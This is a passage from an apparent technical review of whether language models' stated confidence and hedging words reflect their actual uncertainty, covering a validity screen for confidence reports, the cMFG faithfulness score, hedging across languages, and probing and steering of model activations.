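The screen has less data on a more accurate model, because $L$ depends entirely on errors. Even a model that keeps every wrong answer needs 35 errors before the lower end of the interval for $L$ rises above 0.90. A model with an observed $L$ of 0.96 needs 97 errors, and one with an observed $L$ of 0.95 needs 139. A model with 97% accuracy would have to answer about 1,200 questions to make 35 errors and about 4,600 to make 139. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept all but one of their wrong answers and were still Indeterminate. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but the verdict would then apply to those questions.

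High accuracy also makes formulaic confidence look well calibrated. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and on TruthfulQA. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tasks. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards this nearly fixed level. On the science questions, calibration error fell from 0.50 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which was 34% accurate, to 0.02 for the largest, which was 92% accurate. Gemma 3 12B was 89% accurate on the same questions, but its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

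Shen also calculated whether a user could be statistically assured of an error rate below 20% by accepting only answers above some confidence threshold. This was possible for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task. One was the largest Qwen2.5 model on the science questions, where the user could accept 99.8% of the answers with an error rate of 8.1%. The error rate without a threshold was 8.2%, so the model qualified because it was accurate, and its stated confidence contributed almost nothing.

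Testing a model under harder conditions can reveal that its stated confidence barely changes. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), one model's stated confidence had low calibration error on clean images, where the model was 99% accurate. In one low-light condition, the error rose to 0.65 because accuracy collapsed while stated confidence stayed nearly constant.

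A model's AUROC can improve even if its confidence in its wrong answers doesn't fall. In the Atlas, AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the 321 questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of these correctly, but its confidence in the remaining errors hardly fell, and it reported an average confidence of 91 on the 32 questions that only it got wrong. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, by contrast, average confidence in the errors that both models made fell from 89 to 81, which partly explains the rise in AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80.

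### Where high confidence begins

The screen requires numerical reports to be divided into high and low, and the verdict depends heavily on the dividing line. Suppose the earlier model that used only the values 95 and 80 answers 1,000 questions, getting 760 of 800 right at 95 and 60 of 200 right at 80. If reports of 50 or more count as high, the model keeps every answer and is Invalid. If the line is at 90, $L$ is 0.22, $F_p$ is 0.07, and the model is clearly Valid. If the line is at 100, the model withdraws every answer and is Invalid again.

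This matters for Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, which applied the April rules, with the line at 50, to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The study was pre-registered, meaning that he published his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. On 524 trivia questions, an average of 91.7% of the models' reports were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. The screen classified all seven models as invalid.

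Yet item difficulty correlated at 0.50 with stated confidence averaged over the seven models. Cacioli concludes that the models have information about individual items but lose it when they put it into words. But the correlation was calculated from the stated numbers, so they must retain some of that information. It may be very faint in any one model, because averaging removes much of the variation unrelated to difficulty. If that variation were independent between models, a correlation of about 0.21 in each model would be enough to produce 0.50 for the average. A threshold of 50 can't distinguish 90 from 100, so "Invalid" here means that the reports are useless with that threshold, which is a weaker claim than that they are unrelated to the question.

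Asking the models to rate their confidence in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. With this prompt, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The instruction was to classify their confidence without explanation, and they may have done that instead of answering.

The Atlas shows that larger models' results also depend on the threshold. At 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid. At 90, 28 were Valid, four Gemma 3 models were Invalid and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Indeterminate. At 95, Gemma 3 12B also passed, although its AUROC was 0.51. A pass therefore means only that one threshold separates right from wrong answers better than chance, and an investigator who tries several thresholds is more likely to find one that passes by luck. Cacioli recommends choosing the threshold in advance, preferably the one that users will apply.

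The screen also works poorly on reports that take only two values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to predict how often its repeated answers would be right. The pre-registered version used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli included the other questions, which had low confidence targets, AUROC rose to 0.77. Nearly all the reports were then 5 or 95, and accuracy was 22% at 5 and 77% at 95.

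This model's classification changed only from Invalid to Indeterminate. But the November rules would classify it as Valid, since the published counts give an $L$ of 0.23, an $F_p$ of 0.22 and an RBS of −0.55. The Indeterminate classification probably reflects the April screen more than the model.

### What the screen can predict

A validity screen is more convincing if it also predicts something users care about. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (April 2026), Cacioli reported that the screen predicted how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.62 for models the screen classed as valid and 0.36 for those it classed as invalid.

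Most of this agreement follows from arithmetic. For a choice between keeping and withdrawing,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1-\text{RBS}}{2}=\frac{1+(1-F_p)-L}{2}.$$

If $F_p$ stays the same, a higher $L$ must lower the AUROC. The April test's AUROC came from the same answers but was not identical to this one, because it also used the bets. The average of 0.36 for invalid models also included R1's misrecorded refusals. Cacioli now calls the comparison close to circular and reports it only as a description. Among valid models, the correlation between $L$ and AUROC has weakened from −0.80 to −0.40, which is not statistically significant.

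He has also dropped the comparison of average correlations between valid and invalid models. Under the sixth rule, a model counts as valid only if its correlation is significantly positive, so a difference between the groups is guaranteed. The rule also means that the screen can't detect a signal that an ordinary test of the correlation would miss.

The evidence for the thresholds is limited because Cacioli wrote the screen, built the battery and analysed the results himself, and the battery has only 20 models from seven families. He argues that the thresholds are logical boundaries rather than values fitted to the data. For example, a model with an $L$ of 0.95 withdraws only one error in 20, too few for a user to rely on. Moving this threshold anywhere between 0.93 and 0.97 changes none of the 20 verdicts.

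That resolves the concern about one threshold, but not about the whole screen. Cacioli settled the sixth rule and the exclusion of the free-text questions after seeing the same data, and he acknowledges that the new rules need a test on fresh data. When he screened random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Shen's study provides some independent support for the finding that small models' confidence indicates little about their errors, but it did not test Cacioli's screen.

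### Whether a trained policy counts

A sceptic could object that the screen measures a learned policy rather than introspection, because training may have taught the model when to produce KEEP or WITHDRAW.

Cacioli accepts that the screen can't show that a model introspects. He argues that a report can be informative about whether an answer is correct, whether the report comes from introspection or from learned regularities, and that a user deciding which answers to check needs only that information. He compares this to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers but which can be used to measure the sensitivity of any detector.

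The reply is sound for formulaic expression, because a policy can depend on the item. "Always keep" and "withdraw when the question involves an obscure date" are both policies, but only the first is formulaic. The reply also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that one model can predict another's success as well as the other model can predict its own.

But a learned policy may work only in the setting where the model learned it, and the verdicts vary by setting. Across the 20 models, the correlation between keeping and being right in the battery was unrelated to AUROC on the Atlas's general-knowledge questions (a rank correlation of −0.07). R1 failed the battery but had an AUROC of 0.77 when it gave numbers, while three Gemma 3 models passed but had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

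Gemini 3.1 Pro's results differed across three tasks. Its withdrawals in the battery were unrelated to whether it was right, while its numerical confidence on general knowledge had an AUROC of 0.77. Lee found that the model was significantly more confident when it was wrong on a task that involved matching texts to their authors' ages. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice between KEEP and WITHDRAW may measure response style as much as self-monitoring. Prompting also affects the screen's results. Cacioli applied the screen to data that Daniel Yang and colleagues had published in 2024, covering 11 models on ten benchmarks. With the threshold at 90, the share of Invalid results ranged from 19% to 60% across the 17 prompting methods in the data.

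## Whether hedging words match the model's own uncertainty

Cacioli's screen works only when a model rates its answers on request. In ordinary use nobody requests a rating, so the only sign of doubt is the wording of the answer.

### A score for faithful wording

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the measure of faithfulness that most later studies use. They split a response into assertions $A_1,\dots,A_n$. The decisiveness of an assertion, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give to it from the wording alone. The model's confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. The faithfulness of the response is

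$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|.$$

For example, "Barack Obama was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of about 1. If 12 of the 20 further answers agree with the year and the other eight contradict it, the confidence and the faithfulness are both 0.6. Given the same answers, "Barack Obama was probably born in 1961" has a decisiveness of about 0.7 and a faithfulness of 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 answers agreed, the sentence with "probably" would have a faithfulness of 0.7.

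The average of $F$ over a dataset depends heavily on how easy the questions are. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so it would average 0.95 on questions it answers very consistently. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average $F$ within each bin, and average the ten results, so that each level of confidence counts equally. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. With confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall.

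Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with confidence, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) repeats this. But other formulas score higher. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, then

$$\text{cMFG}=1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}.$$

| Wording, whatever the question | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1 | 0.50 |
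| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "The odds are about even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A hedge picked at random | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would be entirely formulaic and still score 0.71. If the model's confidence covers the whole scale, wording that ignores it can score at most 0.75. When a score is below 0.75, an investigator also needs to know whether decisiveness and confidence rise and fall together across items.

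### Judging how certain a sentence sounds

Researchers usually get the decisiveness scores from a second language model acting as a judge. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra. To check this judge, they rewrote 100 answers to include set phrases such as "highly likely" and compared its scores with a survey in which people had assigned a probability to each phrase. They reported that the two generally agreed.

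Liu, Yona and colleagues later retested this scoring method in *MetaFaith* (2025) and got much worse results. The method gave "almost no chance" an average score of 0.91, whereas the median person gave it 0.02, and it gave "about even" 0.81. With their own instructions, the judge gave the two phrases 0.03 and 0.55. Across 300 hedged answers, the new scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the old ones. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same kind of score to hedges inside a model's written reasoning, and its judge reached 0.88 on short answers.

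The fault in the 2024 judge matters most for answers with strong hedges. It has little effect on that year's main finding, because the models Yona and colleagues tested did not hedge unless told to.

### What prompting changes

Those models were five versions of GPT and Gemini, and the questions came from two collections. One, PopQA, asks about many obscure people and works, such as who directed a little-known film. When the models were given no instruction about uncertainty, cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Yona and colleagues then asked the models to hedge when uncertain, with and without worked examples. Of the 20 results, 18 were below 0.60, and the best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge some that they kept changing.

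*MetaFaith* extended the test to 19 models and ten datasets, including science, mathematics and unanswerable questions. Without special instructions, GPT-5 averaged 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.48. When Liu, Yona and colleagues chose the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to 0.64 and 0.61. No single prompt was best for all models.

They then tried metacognitive prompts, which tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. These raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. Prompts without the metacognitive part did not raise it consistently. The models' confidence, as estimated from repeated answers, stayed about the same, so the improvement came from how they worded their answers. The models also refused fewer questions, about 2% compared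 with 7% under the simple request.

Newer models do only somewhat better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 scored 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61 when given a metacognitive prompt. These scores use cMFG\*, a revised metric that corrects a bias in cMFG when a model's confidence covers only part of the scale. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would do about as well as the best of these. But a model that hedges some uncertain answers well and misses others could also score 0.70, so the averages alone can't show whether the models adjusted their hedging to the questions.

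### When calibration and faithfulness conflict

A model whose answers are consistent but often wrong can't be both calibrated and faithful. Suppose it is asked 100 obscure questions repeatedly, never changes its answers, and gets 40 right. Calibrated wording would have a decisiveness of 0.4, and because the model's confidence is 1, faithfulness would also be 0.4. Stating every answer without hedging would be perfectly faithful but would mislead readers on 60 questions. Training the model to match its wording to its accuracy would help readers but lower its faithfulness on such questions.

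*MetaFaith*, which is usually cited as evidence that calibration methods harm faithfulness, tested three methods, none of which involves training the model. Temperature scaling, which rescales confidence estimates using questions with known answers, changed the faithfulness score cMFG by between −0.03 and +0.09. The other two, SAR and FaR, reduced it sharply. For GPT-5-Mini on PopQA, cMFG fell from 0.51 to 0.14 with SAR and to 0.22 with FaR.

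SAR estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, giving more weight to the words that matter most to the answer. It lowered the confidence estimates without changing the wording. FaR has the model recall facts and reflect before it answers, which made the wording more decisive. It also measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, instead of by agreement between samples. In both cases, at least part of the fall in how well the wording matched confidence came from the new confidence estimate rather than from worse hedging. The results show that calibration and matching hedges to confidence are different goals, but they are weak evidence of how training for calibration would affect a model's hedges.

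### Training on faithfully hedged answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained each model on its own answers, with hedges added to match its uncertainty. They had each model answer 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of the model's other answers to the same question that did not contradict it, then added a matching phrase from a list of nine. A share of 0.6 became "likely", 0.25 became "unlikely", and anything above 0.9 became "certain". The method needs no correct answers because it aims to change only how the model expresses its uncertainty.

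Training raised cMFG on PopQA from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in the three models. The largest, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.78 on PopQA and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

OLMo2 13B's cMFG of 0.78 is only just above the limit for a constant hedge, but the model varied its hedges. Eikema and colleagues published how often it used each phrase. If it had chosen phrases at random with those frequencies, its cMFG would have been about 0.63, so its choice of phrase must have depended on its confidence in each answer.

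The trained model's hedges can be strange. More than half of its PopQA answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. This wording matches the model's low confidence in that name, but many readers would take it as a denial and wonder why the model named him.

The training transfers less well to other kinds of task. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues repeated it with two other models and tested them on ten datasets. Average cMFG\* rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. Their results are more mixed than they suggest in describing the benefit as largely confined to factual questions like those used in training. Llama's score on competition mathematics rose from 0.48 to 0.63, while Qwen's score on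 SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a confidence number after each sentence and is rewarded mainly when the number agrees with its repeated answers, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and following the format. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers are. Among attempts with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. A second language model then turns the numbers into hedges.

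With 2,000 PopQA questions for training, this raised the average over the ten datasets to 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Without the self-prediction, the averages were 0.77 and 0.51. The full method scored at least 0.81 on every dataset for both models, including datasets unlike PopQA. Using the same hedge for every item in a dataset could not score that high unless the models' confidence covered only part of the scale, so the numbers very probably vary from item to item. But the second model chooses the hedges, so the result shows that the trained model can supply faithful numbers, not that it hedges faithfully by itself.

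### Whether models have their own use for "perhaps"

All of these scores depend on the assumption that models use words like "probably" to express the same level of confidence as people do. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9 and "probably" whenever it is about 0.5. It would get a poor cMFG, even though anyone who learned how it used these words could infer its confidence from them.

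Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such private vocabularies in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they took all $S$ sentences that contained a given marker $E$ and averaged the model's confidence in them:

$$\text{MIC}_E=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\text{conf}(s).$$

They call this marker internal confidence. They kept markers that occurred at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

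If a model has a private vocabulary, different markers should have clearly different values, but the values were close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Both Gemini 3 models were at 8%, which is a standard deviation of about 0.06 for markers that average 0.80, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. In larger models, the values often formed several separate clusters, so these models may distinguish a few coarse levels of doubt.

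The order of the markers seemed more stable. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by internal confidence on each dataset and correlated the rankings between datasets. The table shows the results when they left out unhedged sentences.

| Model | Rank correlation, all markers | Without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
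| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In four of these five models, much of the consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, most likely because sentences without a hedge regularly had the highest confidence. That would be a content-sensitive signal, since the comparison is between answers within the same dataset. A reader could then learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

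The internal confidence behind the same marker also varied between datasets. For GPT-5 and several other models, its correlation with the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. The correlation was much weaker for Gemini 3 Flash (0.26) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.07). Random hedging would also produce a strong correlation. Suppose a model adds "probably" to a random half of its answers, and its average confidence is 0.9 on one dataset and 0.5 on a harder one. Its average confidence when it says "probably" will be about 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and so will its average confidence when it doesn't hedge. A reader could then learn nothing about an individual item from the hedge. Real models aren't this extreme, because their markers do differ a little within a dataset, but for many of them the confidence behind a hedge seems to depend more on the task than on the word. An investigator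 could test this by measuring how much of the variation in a model's statements is between tasks and how much is between items.

Metacognitive prompts made the markers even less distinct in the four models that Liu and Cohan tested with them. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the spread between markers shrank from 29% to 13% of the mean. This makes the gains in *MetaFaith* look less impressive, because if a prompt makes a model sound less certain about everything, cMFG rises even though the choice of words becomes less informative.

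### Scoring hedges by accuracy

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) had already run a similar test, scoring each marker by the share of answers using it that were right. For instance, GPT-4o said "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of questions and was right in 20, so the marker's value there was 65%. Across seven models and seven datasets, the rankings of markers correlated at only 0.21 on average between datasets. A marker's value correlated at 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset.

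Some of the variation between markers in this study is noise. If a marker appears in ten answers and its true accuracy is 70%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 14 percentage points. When Liu, Zong and colleagues kept only markers with at least 100 answers, the average spread fell from 20% to 12% of the mean. But the rankings did not become more consistent, so noise in rare markers can't explain why the rankings change.

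In their results, the markers' values had an average calibration error of 8 points within a dataset, compared with 17 for the numerical confidence that the same models stated. This seems to favour hedges over numbers, but the markers' values came from other questions in the same dataset, so they already reflected the model's typical accuracy there. Reporting that accuracy for every question would also give a low error. On a different dataset, the markers' error rose to 18 points.

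Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, provide better evidence that hedges contain information about individual questions. They used earlier psychological studies to find the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases. They also fitted separate values to each model, choosing those that best predicted which of its answers were right on 300 questions per dataset. On other questions from the same dataset, the fitted values usually predicted correctness better than the human ones. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 with human values, worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with fitted ones. Elsewhere the fitted values reached 0.72. Because each test used a single dataset, the hedges must have varied with something about the question. The models had worked examples and a list of phrases to use, so their unprompted hedges may be less informative.

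Duan and colleagues also publish 11 of the fitted values. These are probably not probabilities, because all 11 are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's "very likely" has a value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and its "likely" has a value of 0. If the values are ranks, "likely" was the least reliable phrase in the list, far below its place in a human ranking, but the answers that used it were not necessarily all wrong.

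### Disclaimers that come with the subject

A chatbot may end its answers about health with advice to see a doctor. This disclaimer expresses doubt about the whole answer, and the topic alone may trigger it.

Suppose a model adds this advice to every medical answer and to no geography answer, and gets more of the medical questions wrong. The disclaimer would then appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but it couldn't help a patient decide which medical answer to check. The earlier model that said "90%" to any trivia question and "40%" to any olympiad problem had the same fault. To find out whether a real disclaimer is formulaic, an investigator would compare how often it appears on medical questions that the model answers consistently and on those where its answers keep changing. If the disclaimer is about equally common in both groups, it depends on the subject and not on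 the model's confidence in the answer.

A disclaimer that never varies may still be sensible. It could reflect how much harm a medical mistake can do, which is high whether or not the model is sure, rather than how likely the answer is to be wrong. cMFG would mostly not count such a disclaimer anyway, because the score is based on words that weaken a particular claim, and "please see a doctor" leaves the claim as strong as before.

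### How readers understand hedges in different languages

The decisiveness of a phrase also depends on who reads it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages 80 hedged answers each. The readers gave a lower and an upper limit for the probability the AI seemed to assign to each answer being correct. Seven to ten people per language passed the attention checks. The average distance between their limits was 0.22 to 0.29, so even one reader takes a typical hedge to mean a range of probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise represents a hedge as a probability distribution and compares that distribution with the model's confidence.

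Italian and Hindi readers gave the most doubtful answers higher values than readers of the other languages did, and Japanese readers gave the most confident answers lower values. These differences may not be purely cultural, because GPT-5 mini wrote the hedged answers in every language and native speakers did not check all of them before the survey. A phrase meant to sound very doubtful may have sounded more confident in Italian.

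Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They compared four signals of confidence: the probability of the chosen option, agreement among ten samples, hedges converted to distributions, and stated percentages. Option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement among samples, hedges, and percentages. Averaged over models and methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain the gap.

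Calibration can't show whether hedges are more formulaic in some languages than in others. Whether Japanese readers take a phrase to mean 0.7 or 0.8 matters little for that question, because a shift that affects all of a model's hedges equally doesn't change their order. The difference matters more to readers who have to act on the answer. A model's hedges could match its uncertainty as English speakers understand them, but a literal translation could still mislead speakers of other languages about how sure the model is.

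## What activations reveal about stated doubt

A model that gives "90%" as its confidence on every question may have no information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or it may have that information and not use it when stating its confidence. Researchers can't tell which is true from the model's text, but they might be able to from its activations, which they can read and change in any model whose weights are public.

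### Probing, steering and patching

At every layer of a model, each token has a list of activations, usually a few thousand numbers long. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from these numbers, such as whether an answer is right. If it succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the model may not use it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. When the models had to rate their own confidence, they used almost only two values, and their error rates were about the same at both.

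A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes at the end of the question to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, most of the probes became informative within the first 5% of the layers, but a classifier that used only the words of the question matched or beat them at that depth in 9 of 11 cases. The probes' best layers beat the classifier in every case, though choosing the best of 21 layers favours the probe. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a similar control scored only 0.56 at predicting whether a model would change its answer, so wording doesn't explain every successful probe. A probe may also learn something specific to one dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes separated right from wrong answers in 11 models with an AUROC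 of 0.80–0.97. Probes trained on a single dataset scored only 0.39–0.66 on others, although training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 in most models.

*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model is running, so $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$. If stated confidence rises with $\alpha$, the direction can affect it. The effect should be larger than that of a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance may change the output. Steering doesn't show that the activations move along this direction without intervention when a question is hard. Even a model that outputs 95% confidence for every question might have a direction that lowers the number, so successful steering is no evidence that stated confidence is sensitive to content.

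*Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can copy the activations at one token from a run in which the model was confident into a run in which it was not. If the model's stated confidence rises, those activations carry information that affects it. The researcher can also replace the activations with their average over many questions. If this disrupts the stated confidence, the model was relying on information that the averaging removed. Neither test shows that the information is accurate.

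### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues used steering to study the wording of doubt. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions, with a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty, and a larger model scored the doubt in each answer. They then selected the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question within each group and took the difference:

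$$r=\frac{\bar h_{\text{doubtful}}-\bar h_{\text{certain}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{doubtful}}-\bar h_{\text{certain}}\rVert}.$$

Adding $r$ to the activations made the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. This worked in all three models, though more weakly in Qwen2.5. A direction calculated from TriviaQA also worked on two other datasets. However, $r$ may not be the only such direction. *U-Space* (2026) uses separate directions for four categories of uncertainty, and steering along the one for ambiguity lowered a model's confidence in a chosen part of its reasoning.

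A direction that controls how doubtful an answer sounds could still be only weakly related to the model's own uncertainty. Ji and colleagues compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The table shows the correlation between the two and, in brackets, the share of questions the model refused to answer.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
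|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5%) | 0.38 (9%) | 0.05 (43%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (2%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.15 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (4%) | 0.31 (8%) | 0.08 (37%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (1%) | 0.49 (4%) | 0.59 (14%) |

Refusals probably account for much of Llama 3.1 8B's formulaic-looking 0.05 on PopQA, because consistent refusals combine high doubt with low entropy. The model's expressed doubt on PopQA averaged 0.61 for wrong answers and 0.17 for right ones, a wider gap than on TriviaQA (0.50 and 0.16). The average for wrong answers seems to include refusals, but choosing which questions to refuse is also a way of responding to content.

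Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make the wording match the entropy. When their method flagged an answer as a likely error, they added more of the direction the further the expressed doubt fell below the entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong but sounded confident fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, averaged over the three datasets. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Adding random directions to the same kind of flagged answers reduced the confident errors to 28.0%, so over 40% of the improvement did not depend on this particular direction.

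### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a model's information about its own accuracy and compared it with the confidence the model states. They mainly studied the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used one prompt to get only an answer and another to get only the model's rating of its confidence that it could answer correctly.

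Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5, on new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the activations. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor confidence reports are "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

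The right angle is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. If $a$ is the accuracy direction, $c$ the confidence direction and $\Sigma$ the matrix of covariances between activations, the correlation between the two probes' predictions is

$$\rho=\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma c}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}\Sigma a)(c^{\top}\Sigma c)}}.$$

The cosine between two probe directions doesn't account for $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. Their directions are orthogonal, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.9. Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy depends on the correlation between the predictions, not on the angle between the directions.

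The cosine also depended on how it was calculated. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low-confidence questions from those for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two differences reached +0.26, a modest agreement.

When Miao and Ungar used a third prompt to request both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to the reasoning, which they think disrupts the model's assessment of itself. But in their published prompt the rating comes before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal must therefore come from the changed instructions or from preparation for the task, not from completed reasoning. It still shows that the relation between confidence and accuracy inside a model can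 depend on the prompt.

To find a steering direction, the researchers asked each question with 11 different notes about how confident to be. For each question, they subtracted the activations that led to low confidence ratings from those that led to high ones, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancelled out. Steering Llama along this direction moved its average confidence rating on competition mathematics from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Directions from the mathematics questions also worked on other subjects, though much more weakly in Qwen2.5. Because the notes told the model how confident to be, the direction may represent an instructed tone more than a judgment about the question.

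Finally, they steered the rating to match the accuracy probe. For each mathematics question, the probe predicted the model's success rate before the model answered, and a formula fitted to other questions converted the prediction into a steering strength. The table gives errors in percentage points. The error per question is the average distance between a question's mean rating and the model's actual success rate on that question.

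| | Calibration error before | After | Error per question before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

These large gains confirm that the activations contain useful information about a question before the model answers it. But the probe was trained on the model's real success rates, and the steering only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. An investigator could show users that estimate directly. The result doesn't show whether the model uses the same information in its unaided ratings.

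### Confidence stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how unaided confidence ratings arise. Its main tests used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on TriviaQA. The prompt gave the question and Gemma's earlier answer, then a line break and instructions to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote the category. The ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

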